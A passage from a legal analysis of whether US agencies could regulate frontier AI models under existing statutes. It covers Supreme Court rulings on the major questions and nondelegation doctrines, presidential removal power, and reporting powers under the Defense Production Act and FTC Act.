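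Roberts also wrote a section on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined it, so it is not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. In it, Roberts noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. When Congress lets Presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, such as a cap of 15 percent and a deadline of 150 days. The stakes were also far larger than in any earlier case. The government said the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

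The government asked for two exceptions to the doctrine, one of them for emergency statutes. Roberts rejected that exception, reasoning that officials who hold emergency powers tend to declare emergencies. Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis over four decades ago. Only three justices signed this passage, but a majority had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*. An agency that acts on AI under a vaguely worded emergency statute should therefore expect courts to apply the doctrine.

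The government did better with the other exception, for foreign affairs. Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, wrote in dissent that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that Congress deliberately writes such statutes broadly because the President needs room to bargain and respond. Roberts answered that peacetime tariffs belong to Congress alone, whatever their effect on other countries, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers over foreign affairs. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine might have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, but he thought Kavanaugh's exception was far too broad because climate change and pandemics also cross borders.

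Kavanaugh also thought IEEPA was clear enough to pass the test. In 1976 the Court had unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a provision that allowed him to "adjust" imports but didn't mention fees or tariffs. Kavanaugh found it odd that a President could block every product from China under IEEPA but could not charge a $1 tariff on one.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the majority's result without the major questions doctrine. She counted 99 separate powers in IEEPA by pairing each of its nine verbs with each of the eleven kinds of transaction that follow them. None of the other 98 lets the President raise revenue, so she saw no reason to think the disputed one did. Jackson added that the statute's committee reports describe a power to control and freeze foreign property, not to tax it.

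### What kind of rule is it?

Gorsuch thinks the doctrine enforces the Constitution. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so officials who make rules are acting as its agents, and courts have long required agents to show clear authority for anything extraordinary. He cites an English case of 1786 in which a company of knife makers, which had broad power from Parliament to regulate its members, seized forks it considered badly made. The court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted a power to confiscate goods. An Alabama case of 1857 is closer to AI licensing. The town of Cahaba had express power to license liquor sellers and set the fee at $1,000. The court ruled that so high a fee amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly allow. On this view, even an agency with some power to license AI models would need specific words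 before it could use licensing to keep them off the market. Gorsuch doesn't insist on any particular phrase, and he said that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff".

Barrett thinks the doctrine is only a way of reading statutes carefully. A reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, because the Constitution gives it the power to make laws. In her best-known example, from *Nebraska*, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. The children have fun, but few people would think the parent had agreed to the trip. They might think so if the parent had left tickets to the park on the kitchen counter. Barrett accepts such clues in statutes as well. An agency with a broadly worded power over AI might persuade her by showing that Congress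 had paid for a laboratory to test models and a staff to decide on their release, but Gorsuch would probably still require explicit wording in the statute.

Gorsuch doubts that common sense explains the babysitter case. He points out that nobody would object to the trip if one parent had left the children with the other. People object, he argues, because the babysitter has only borrowed authority. Barrett replies that judges should not reject the most natural reading of a statute to protect Congress from itself.

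Kagan rejects the doctrine. She believes the Court used it in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* to take away powers that Congress had granted. She would read a statute's words in context and apply some common sense about how Congress usually delegates. Gorsuch accused her of using the doctrine under another name, because she had read broad words generously in the earlier cases and narrowly in this one. She answered that she "almost regret[s]" to tell him she is not a convert. Her approach would give real weight to a broad grant of power over AI, but the agency could still lose.

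The table shows which test each justice would probably apply, if all nine held to what they wrote or joined in February 2026.

| Justices | Agency rule on AI inside the United States | AI measure under a foreign affairs statute |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | Clear words for any extraordinary power | The same, perhaps relaxed where the President has constitutional powers of his own |
| Roberts | Clear authorization | Open, except for tariffs |
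| Barrett | The most natural reading, with an expectation that Congress makes big decisions | Open, except for tariffs |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Clear authorization | Ordinary reading |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading | Ordinary reading |

Six justices would apply some version of the major questions doctrine to a domestic AI rule, since Kavanaugh and the two who joined him still support it in domestic cases. A different six would decline to apply it to a foreign affairs statute. The government therefore has a stronger case when it restricts the sale of a model to foreign buyers than when it restricts the release of the same model to Americans. It can still lose on an ordinary reading of the statute, as it did over tariffs.

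### A rule requiring approval before release

Suppose a 1972 statute lets a consumer safety agency issue rules "necessary to protect the public from unreasonable risks" in products sold across state lines. For fifty years the agency has used this power to set design standards, require warnings and order recalls. Now it issues a rule that no company may release a frontier model until the agency has reviewed its safety tests and approved the model. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI*, call this approval regulation, which they define as a system where a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the government grants or refuses a license based at least partly on the results.

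A judge would begin with the ordinary meaning of the statute. If an AI model is not a "product", or if protecting the public from risks doesn't include keeping a product off the market in advance, the agency loses. The major questions doctrine matters only if the agency gets past this step, which it might, because the statute's words are very broad.

The economic and political weight of the rule would be hard to deny. One agency would decide whether and when the most capable AI models go on sale. Months of lost sales would cost companies far more than the paperwork, and many other businesses would have to wait for tools they had planned to use. In *West Virginia*, the Court pointed to billions of dollars in compliance costs, and in the eviction case to nearly $50 billion. Opponents of the AI rule could probably produce an estimate in that range.

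The agency's history would also count against it, because it has never required approval before sale for any product. Its lawyers would fairly say that it never had the chance to use the power on frontier models, because there were none. Presidents had faced trade deficits for decades without using IEEPA to impose tariffs, which suggests that they didn't think they could. An agency's failure to regulate a technology that didn't exist doesn't suggest that it thought it lacked the power. But the justices have not been very receptive to this reasoning. In the case about OSHA's vaccine rule, Gorsuch counted it against the agency that its statute was forty years older than the pandemic.

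The statute's wording would probably lead a court to strike down the rule. "Necessary to protect the public from unreasonable risks" closely resembles the language in the eviction case, where Congress had authorized regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The Court did not accept that language as authority to stop landlords from evicting tenants, even though evictions plainly could spread the virus.

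The agency's expertise would help it only if that expertise were relevant to the rule. Staff who know about cribs and space heaters are not obviously qualified to judge whether an AI model can break into a corporate network. The same rule would look more natural coming from an agency that had tested AI models for years.

Finally, opponents of an AI rule would look for failed bills on the same subject. If members of Congress had proposed a licensing system for frontier models and failed to pass it, a court could treat the failure as a sign that Congress had kept the decision for itself. Supporters of regulation therefore risk weakening the case for acting under existing law each time they introduce a bill that fails. But a bill's failure is poor evidence of what Congress intended. A bill may fail because its opponents think that agencies already have the power, or because Congress ran out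 of time.

The rule would be vulnerable even with the justices who reject the doctrine. In the part of *Learning Resources* that binds lower courts, the Supreme Court gave great weight to how Congress usually grants the power at issue. Mark and Scher describe three existing approval systems that could serve as models for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies both the design of an aircraft and its production. The FDA reviews a drug after laboratory and clinical research and before it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it. Congress set up each of these systems in a statute that expressly provides for approval. A judge who followed Kagan's method could easily conclude that Congress uses explicit language when it wants to require companies to get approval first.

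This largely supports Mark and Scher, who say that Congress will have to pass new legislation before agencies can approve models, because of the major questions doctrine and other parts of administrative law. *Learning Resources* has strengthened their conclusion for domestic rules since they wrote in September 2025. Their "will" is slightly too strong in general, because *Biden v. Missouri* shows that a major rule can survive under general wording if it resembles what the agency has always done. The doctrine also may not apply to a measure that Congress authorized for dealing with foreign countries, but neither exception would help a consumer agency that relies on a 1972 statute.

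### A rule requiring incident reports

Suppose instead that the same agency requires AI developers to report, within three days, any case in which a model they have released causes serious injury or breaks into someone's computer system without permission. The developer may keep selling the model. The 1972 statute also lets the agency require manufacturers to report hazards, and the agency has collected injury reports on other products for decades.

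In deciding whether a rule raises a major question, the justices weigh the power that the government claims, not the size of the industry. Opponents would say that any AI rule qualifies because AI is of vast economic and political significance. But asking a trillion-dollar company for a three-page report does not give an agency control of the company. Complying with this rule takes mostly staff time, the agency has used the power before, and the statute mentions reports. The agency needs no special knowledge of AI to handle the reports, though it does need it to make good use of them. If Congress had considered and dropped a bill on AI incidents, that would matter less where the agency already had an express power to ask for reports.

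The rule would still have to fit the statute. If "hazards" in the 1972 Act means physical dangers to consumers, the part of the rule about computer break-ins might fail on an ordinary reading, even if the rule is modest. An agency with no reporting clause would have a harder time, because it would have to argue that reports are "necessary to protect" the public. That argument is much more plausible for reports than for a ban on unapproved releases, but it would also depend on how a judge read the words.

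An agency could also make a reporting rule easier to challenge by adding a waiting period. If companies had to report dangerous abilities before release and then wait for the agency's reply, the wait would work as an approval requirement, and a court would probably treat it as one whatever the agency called it. Requiring companies to notify the agency but not to wait would be legally safer. The agency would learn about a dangerous model in days, but it would need some other power to act.

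### The case for the doctrine

Supporters say that the doctrine keeps the largest decisions with people whom voters can remove. Members of Congress have to vote if Congress is to require companies to get permission before releasing AI models, but if an agency finds that power in a fifty-year-old statute, members can praise or blame the agency without taking a position. Gorsuch adds that mistakes in the executive's favor are hard to undo. Once a court reads a vague statute as giving the President a power, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law, which the President can veto. If a court wrongly denies the power, Congress can still grant it whenever it has the votes.

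Gorsuch also argues that laws which need broad support in Congress tend to last, so people can plan around them. By contrast, after announcing his worldwide tariffs, President Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent in less than a week, and to 125 percent the next day. An AI developer planning a training run that takes many months, and an investor paying for it, would value stable rules.

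People who want strong AI regulation have their own reason to take this seriously. The vague words that would let one President hold back a dangerous model would also let another hold back a model from a company that had criticized him. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, raised a similar worry in July about the White House's handling of frontier models. It dislikes approval systems like the FDA's and considers them unsuitable for AI, but it preferred them to what the White House was doing because such systems must make decisions on technical grounds and under congressional oversight.

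### The case against it

Critics complain that nobody can say in advance what counts as major. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the doctrine has no precise definition and that judges, who first used it to limit deference to agencies, now more often treat it as a presumption against agency power. The article recommends that the Court apply it sparingly. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, who both support the doctrine, agreed on four factors for judging whether Congress had spoken clearly. When they applied these to the same tariffs, Kavanaugh found that all four favored the President, and Gorsuch found that three went against him. An agency's lawyers can hardly expect to predict the result for an AI rule when two of the doctrine's strongest supporters disagree this much.

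The other main criticism, which matters more for AI, is that the doctrine makes new problems harder to deal with than old ones. A new problem nearly always requires an agency to use its power in a way it has not tried before, under a statute written with something else in mind. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan argued, much as she later did in *Loper Bright*, that Congress cannot foresee everything, and concluded that it writes broad statutes on purpose. If judges treat broad wording as a reason for suspicion, Congress loses a tool it chose to use. Gorsuch agrees that no statute can anticipate everything, but he thinks the gaps are where officials will be tempted to take power that Congress did not give them.

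Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends on how quickly Congress can respond. After *Brown & Williamson*, Congress took nine years to give the FDA power over tobacco, a product already widely known to be dangerous. With frontier models, a delay that long would be a serious drawback to weigh against the benefit of accountability. The major questions doctrine concerns how judges read statutes, so it gives them no ground for striking down a statute that clearly tells an agency to approve AI models. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* is therefore wrong about Congress when it compares the doctrine to a shark ready to obstruct any action on AI by Congress or by agencies.

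The uncertainty is a problem even before any judge rules, since an agency may spend years on a rule and learn only at the end that it never had the power to make it. Its lawyers would be sensible to choose smaller rules that resemble what the agency has done before, such as requirements for reports, records and warnings. These are easier to defend, and they may be more useful than they seem in the early years of a technology, since Congress would need reports of real incidents to write a better law. But they will not stop the release of a model the agency already believes is dangerous.

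## Could a court find that Congress gave away too much power, or gave it to the wrong body?

A grant of power can be unconstitutional even when Congress has made it clearly. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to anyone else, but courts uphold a statute if it contains an intelligible principle, meaning a standard that guides and limits whoever uses the power. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutory grants for lacking one, both in 1935, so an AI statute with even modest limits would probably survive. Congress has less freedom in choosing who decides. A private auditor can advise on an AI model but can't make the final decision, and since June 2026 the President has been able to fire the members of a regulatory commission at will.

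### From import duties to sex offenders

The intelligible principle test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the President to adjust import duties so that they made up the difference between the cost of producing goods at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress could leave the calculation to the President because it had told him what to aim for.

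Both grants of power that the Court rejected were in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, part of President Roosevelt's response to the Depression. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a section that let him ban certain shipments of oil without saying when he should. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, it struck down his power to approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, because the Act gave little guidance beyond the general goal of reviving the economy.

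The Court has since accepted some very loose wording. Agencies may regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" gas rates, and limit air pollution to the level "requisite to protect the public health". EPA used the last of these standards to set its 2024 limit on fine particles. But Congress must give more guidance when it grants power over the whole economy than when it grants power over a technical detail, as Justice Antonin Scalia explained when the Court upheld the air pollution standard in 2001.

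The Supreme Court came close to abandoning the intelligible principle test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had created a national registration system for sex offenders and let the Attorney General decide how it applied to people convicted before the law passed. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the provision by reading it narrowly, as requiring the Attorney General to register those people as soon as feasible. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. Justice Alito voted to uphold the provision but said he would reconsider the test if a majority wanted to.

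Gorsuch proposed a stricter test. Under it, Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct, though it may let an agency fill in details. Congress may also write a rule that applies only once an official finds a certain fact, and it may give the executive branch duties that aren't legislative, such as some in foreign affairs.

### The telephone subsidy case

The next big challenge reached the justices in 2025. Since 1996, telecommunications companies have had to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the charge every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and companies may pass the charge on to their customers. The charge was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. The statute sets no maximum and requires only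 that the contributions be "sufficient" to support the programs.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. It also attacked the intelligible principle test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The group said the framers understood the Constitution to bar Congress from announcing vague aspirations and leaving an agency to turn them into rules.

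In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices rejected the challenge and kept the test. Kagan wrote for the majority that a statute passes if it makes clear the general policy the agency must follow and the boundaries it can't cross, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed.

Kagan read the word "sufficient" as a limit that rules out too much money as well as too little. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people hasn't followed instructions if they order 500 pizzas. The statute also names the people the fund should help, and it generally lets the FCC subsidize only services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of households. Adjusted for inflation, the program cost $8.4 billion in 2024, up from $7.4 billion in 1999, and Kagan took this small increase as evidence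 that the limits worked.

Kagan's reasoning about changing technology is especially useful for AI. The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC must update as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan answered that a program tied to a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago, and that Congress may let an agency adapt as long as the same criteria apply throughout.

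Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. They considered the contributions a tax, and thought a statute that lets an agency collect a tax must set a rate or at least a cap. Kagan replied that a cap could be meaningless, since the dissent's rule would allow Congress to let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but not to tell it to collect only what a well-defined program needs. She seems right that a number is a poor measure of an agency's discretion. Gorsuch had a better point about the criteria. The FCC itself had said in 1997 that it had to consider all of them but that a service need not meet each one. Kagan read them as mandatory, and the government's lawyer agreed at oral argument. The FCC won the case, but Kagan's reading removed some of the flexibility it had claimed.

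The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) called it "another bad year for nondelegation". Roberts had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, but this time he joined Kagan's majority opinion. Kavanaugh, who had written in 2019 that Gorsuch's ideas might deserve further consideration, defended the existing test at length. Gorsuch therefore needs two more votes for a majority.

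### Two clauses on dangerous AI

Suppose Congress passes a one-sentence AI law: "The agency may restrict any AI system it finds dangerous." Under the majority's test, this law might survive, but it would be vulnerable. "Dangerous" is a criterion, whereas the statute in *Panama Refining* gave the President none, and it's hardly vaguer than "public interest". But the Court has upheld such phrases only after looking at the rest of the statute to see what they mean, and this law has no other text. The law also covers every AI system, from spam filters to frontier models, so it needs to give the agency more guidance than a law granting a narrow power would.

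If the clause were part of a longer statute, a court would probably uphold it by reading it narrowly. In a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukemia, the leading opinion held that OSHA must find a significant risk before it limits a substance, partly because a broader reading might have made the statute unconstitutional. A judge might likewise limit "dangerous" to a serious risk of death or injury, which would save the statute but exclude models that can only break into computer networks.

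Under Gorsuch's test, the clause would almost certainly fail, because the agency would decide for itself what companies may not do. Some historical evidence counts against his test. Kavanaugh pointed out that in 1794 Congress let President Washington impose embargoes on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it. Gorsuch could reply that embargoes belong to foreign affairs, where the President has powers of his own.

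Now suppose the law says that the agency may suspend the release of a model for up to a year if it finds, in writing and after testing, either of two things:

- the model can substantially help someone kill large numbers of people
- the model can disable power, water or hospital systems without human direction

This clause would easily pass the majority's test. It contains a policy, a time limit and findings that a judge can check against the test results. It would probably satisfy Gorsuch too, because Congress has chosen the harms and the agency only has to find out whether a model can cause them. He might object to "substantially", which leaves some judgment to the agency, but that looks more like a detail than a policy. (The Court unanimously upheld a power to ban drugs temporarily, which also depends on required findings, in *Touby v. United States*, in 1991.)

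The second clause is safer in court, but it leaves out any danger Congress didn't think of. Congress could let the agency add harms "of comparable gravity" to the list. Kagan's opinion supports this, since she accepted a provision that lets the FCC add its own principles if they are consistent with the rest of the Act. The three dissenters would probably resist.

Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion, which no other justice joined, that the nondelegation doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign policy. On that view, a power to stop the export of a dangerous model would be easier to defend than a power to stop its release at home. The same is true under the major questions doctrine.

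### Private auditors and standards bodies

The government has few people who can test a frontier model, so some proposals would give the work to private auditors. Such a system would have to satisfy a related rule, the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. It objected that the law gave private parties power over companies whose interests often conflicted with their own. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

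The challengers in *Consumers' Research* also relied on this doctrine, because a private company owned by an association of telecommunications carriers runs the Universal Service Fund. The six-justice majority found the arrangement lawful. The FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and can review any of its decisions afresh. The company may not make policy; it estimates costs and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. The FCC checks these figures before using them to set the charge.

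The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Justice Kagan answered that the test is whether the company's advice can take effect without the agency's approval, not how readily the agency approves. Justice Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private parties.

An AI auditor could therefore run tests that an agency has designed, report the results and recommend that the agency block a model. The agency could accept nearly every recommendation, but it would need the power to refuse, and letting developers appeal to the agency would be wise. The auditor could even belong to the AI industry, as the fund's manager belongs to the telecommunications industry, though the public might trust such an auditor less.

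The system would be vulnerable if developers needed an auditor's certificate to release a model and the agency couldn't overrule the auditor. It would be even more vulnerable if the leading AI companies controlled the auditor and could keep smaller rivals off the market, which is close to what the coal producers did in *Carter Coal*.

Standards bodies raise the same problem, though less obviously. An agency can read a private group's testing standard and adopt it as a rule, as OSHA did with many industry standards in its early years. But if the rule says that companies must follow the standard "as amended from time to time", the private group can change the law without the agency's agreement. Adopting one fixed version avoids this, but that version will go out of date.

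One compromise would be to adapt the FCC's system, in which each quarter's charge takes effect 14 days after the FCC publishes it unless the agency changes it. A standards body could propose new test questions every quarter, and an AI agency could check and publish them on a similar timetable. This would work for technical updates within an existing rule. But how capable a model must be before the government restricts it is a policy choice, which the agency would have to make itself, normally by notice and comment.

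### An AI commission that the President can fire

Congress has often given sensitive work to commissions whose members the President could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which dates from 1914 and has five members with seven-year terms. In 1935, the Court upheld this protection from removal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, on the same day that it struck down Roosevelt's industrial codes in *Schechter Poultry*.

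In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who can't do the work alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it. In 1935, the Court had described the FTC as partly legislative and partly judicial, with no executive power. Roberts found that description impossible to defend today. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties under about 80 statutes, and he considered all of these activities executive.

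An AI commission that could write rules, license models or order a company to withdraw one would clearly fall under the ruling. Congress could still give it several members with long terms and seats for both parties, but the President could fire everyone from the other party. Trump did this at the FTC, which had only two members left when the Court ruled. If Congress protected the members from removal anyway, a court would probably strike down that clause and leave the commission's powers in place, as the justices have done before. Congress could try to prevent this by adding that the commission loses its powers if its members lose their protection.

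The justices left a few exceptions open. One is the Federal Reserve, because it resembles the national banks of the early republic. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court ruled the same day that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her for cause. An AI commission has no similar historical precedent. A body that only investigates and informs Congress might also keep its independence, so an AI board that examined accidents and published reports, without giving orders, would have the best chance. Even this isn't certain, since Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

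Using private auditors wouldn't make oversight independent of the President either. The auditors themselves may be independent, but an agency must have the last word over them, and the President can now fire the people who run the agency. Congress can still require the agency to publish the auditors' findings, so that the public can see when an official ignores them.

### Is a fast power safer in the President's hands?

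Opponents of the ruling fear that Presidents will use agencies to help friends and punish enemies. Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, thought that some decisions should depend on expertise and judgment as well as who holds office. The ABA Journal described the FTC firings as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this fear. He warned that a President who controls every agency can attack a company from several directions. A business that survived an FCC investigation might then face an FTC rule against its ordinary practices. He also mentioned that in 2025 the FCC chairman publicly threatened further action against broadcasters after a late-night host made remarks the chairman disliked.

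Speed makes the problem worse for AI. An agency that can stop a model in a day has no time for public comment, and a judge may not see the case until the company has lost weeks of sales. The experts who test models may not feel free to object if a President uses this power against a critic. Gorsuch noted that the administration had moved to weaken job protections for tens of thousands of positions in executive and independent agencies.

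Roberts argued the opposite, that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge, while a commission lets everyone blame someone else. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that a single executive acts with more energy and speed than a committee, and recalled George Washington's complaints about delay under the committees that ran the Revolutionary War. Citing an article Kagan wrote in 2001, before she became a judge, he also argued that an agency free of the President is still subject to politics because it comes to depend more on Congress.

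This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI. A commission divided evenly between the parties might deadlock while a dangerous model spread, and nobody would clearly be at fault. A President who had the power to stop the model but didn't use it would have to explain why.

But elections are a weak check on this kind of power. Voters may never learn that an official cleared a model, and few would base their vote for President on it. The accountability Roberts describes would work much better if the statute required written findings and prompt publication, because voters and judges would have something to examine. The same requirements would limit the abuse Sotomayor fears. They matter more after *Slaughter*, since Congress can no longer rely on a commission's independence to restrain such abuse.

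Presidential control may also slow routine rules. In 2025 Trump extended White House review to many independent agencies, so an AI commission's rules would probably go through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) like other agencies' rules.

### Gorsuch's call for tighter limits

Gorsuch said explicitly that *Slaughter* should lead to tighter limits on delegation. He thought Congress gave commissions so much power partly because it believed the President would not control them. As he had argued in the tariff case, a President would probably veto a law taking the power back, so he urged the Supreme Court to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, along with the rule against vague laws and the right to a jury. He saw only two options: let Presidents use all these powers, or start applying the Constitution's limits to them.

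No other justice joined his opinion, not even Thomas or Alito. Sotomayor agreed that the risks were real but wanted to address them by keeping the commissions independent. Kavanaugh's reasoning in *Consumers' Research* weighs against Gorsuch's conclusion. He had worried about broad grants to independent agencies because no elected official would answer for their decisions. He suggested either letting the President fire the agencies' leaders or applying a stricter nondelegation test to those agencies. The Court has now chosen the first remedy, so Kavanaugh has less reason to want the second. Gorsuch's best hope may be the three dissenters, who trusted agencies with broad powers partly because they were independent. If two of them changed their minds, and Thomas and Alito sided with him, he would have a majority. A clause that let an agency restrict any AI system it found "dangerous" would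 then be among the easiest targets.

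## What can agencies do about frontier AI under existing laws?

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to approve frontier models or keep them off the market. Agencies can use older statutes to collect information, punish false claims and regulate particular products that contain AI, and most of these uses would probably survive in court. Apart from export control law, which covers transfers to foreigners, none of these statutes is well suited to holding back a model because of what it can do. The government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements for that.

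### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could get American industry to supply what the military needed. Because this requires knowing what industry can produce, the President may obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries.

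On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. About three months later, the White House announced that Commerce had begun compelling these reports.

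A permanent rule took longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, proposed one in September 2024, titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and Commerce never finished it.

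The reporting duty therefore ended because of an election, not a court ruling. Trump's revocation withdrew the instruction to Commerce but did not change the power the Act grants, so a later President could use it again.

A rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act would probably hold up in court. The Act lets the president obtain information "in his discretion", the kind of express grant that Chief Justice Roberts told judges to respect in *Loper Bright*, although they would still decide its limits. Opponents would argue that the power covers only the Act's own programs. A survey of who can make artillery shells helps the government order shells, they would say, while a developer's safety tests help it judge whether a model is dangerous, which isn't the Act's purpose. The government could reply that the Act defines national defense to include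 homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That reply is strong for tests of whether a model can break into a power company's network, but weak for tests of harms unrelated to defense. The major questions doctrine should not be a major obstacle, since reports cost little and Commerce has collected them from other industries for decades.

Presidents have read "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants. But this is weak evidence of what judges would accept, because the money comes from a different part of the Act and few people can sue over a subsidy, whereas any AI developer could sue over a duty to report.

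The Defense Production Act also lets the President make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, but a court would be unlikely to let him use that power to stop the release of a model. He must first find that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. "Scarce" is a bad fit for a model because a developer can copy it for almost nothing, even if the chips that run it are in short supply. The power also exists to get goods to the government, whereas blocking a release would keep a model away from everyone else.

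The Act also keeps expiring. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). An August draft of the autumn stopgap spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would extend it to December 11. The President signed the spending law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the Energy Department was still committing money under the Act in October. The Act therefore appears to be in force in early December, with about a week left. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. Until a bill like that passes, the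 legal basis for an AI reporting rule would be uncertain every time Congress missed a deadline.

### False claims and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban isn't limited to particular technologies, so it covers AI companies too.

Deception is the easier charge. If a developer advertises that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks but its own tests show otherwise, the FTC can bring a case without writing a new rule, and a court would readily allow it.

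The FTC's authority over unfair practices could reach further. Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. The best precedents concern data security. In 2015 an appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham over weak security that hackers had exploited. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable security program, because the order was too vague about what the company had to do.

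Both decisions would complicate an FTC case against a developer that carelessly released a hacking tool. The theory is plausible, but the FTC would have to name specific precautions the developer should have taken. It would also have to explain who the injured consumers are, since a hospital attacked with the tool may never have dealt with the developer. If the FTC went further and declared it unfair to release any frontier model without its approval, it would very probably lose under the major questions doctrine.

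A rule for the whole industry would be slow as well. Since 1975 the FTC has had to follow a more demanding procedure than ordinary notice and comment when it defines unfair or deceptive practices by rule. It must first announce that it is considering a rule and take comments on the idea. It must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and offer an informal hearing at which interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. The prevalence requirement is particularly hard to meet for frontier AI, because the first release of a model with a dangerous new ability is not yet a prevalent practice.

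The FTC's rule on making subscriptions easier to cancel shows that rulemaking under existing law can take years and still fail in court. The agency began work in 2019 and finished in October 2024. In July 2025, days before companies had to comply, an appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, a ground that did not depend on *Loper Bright*.

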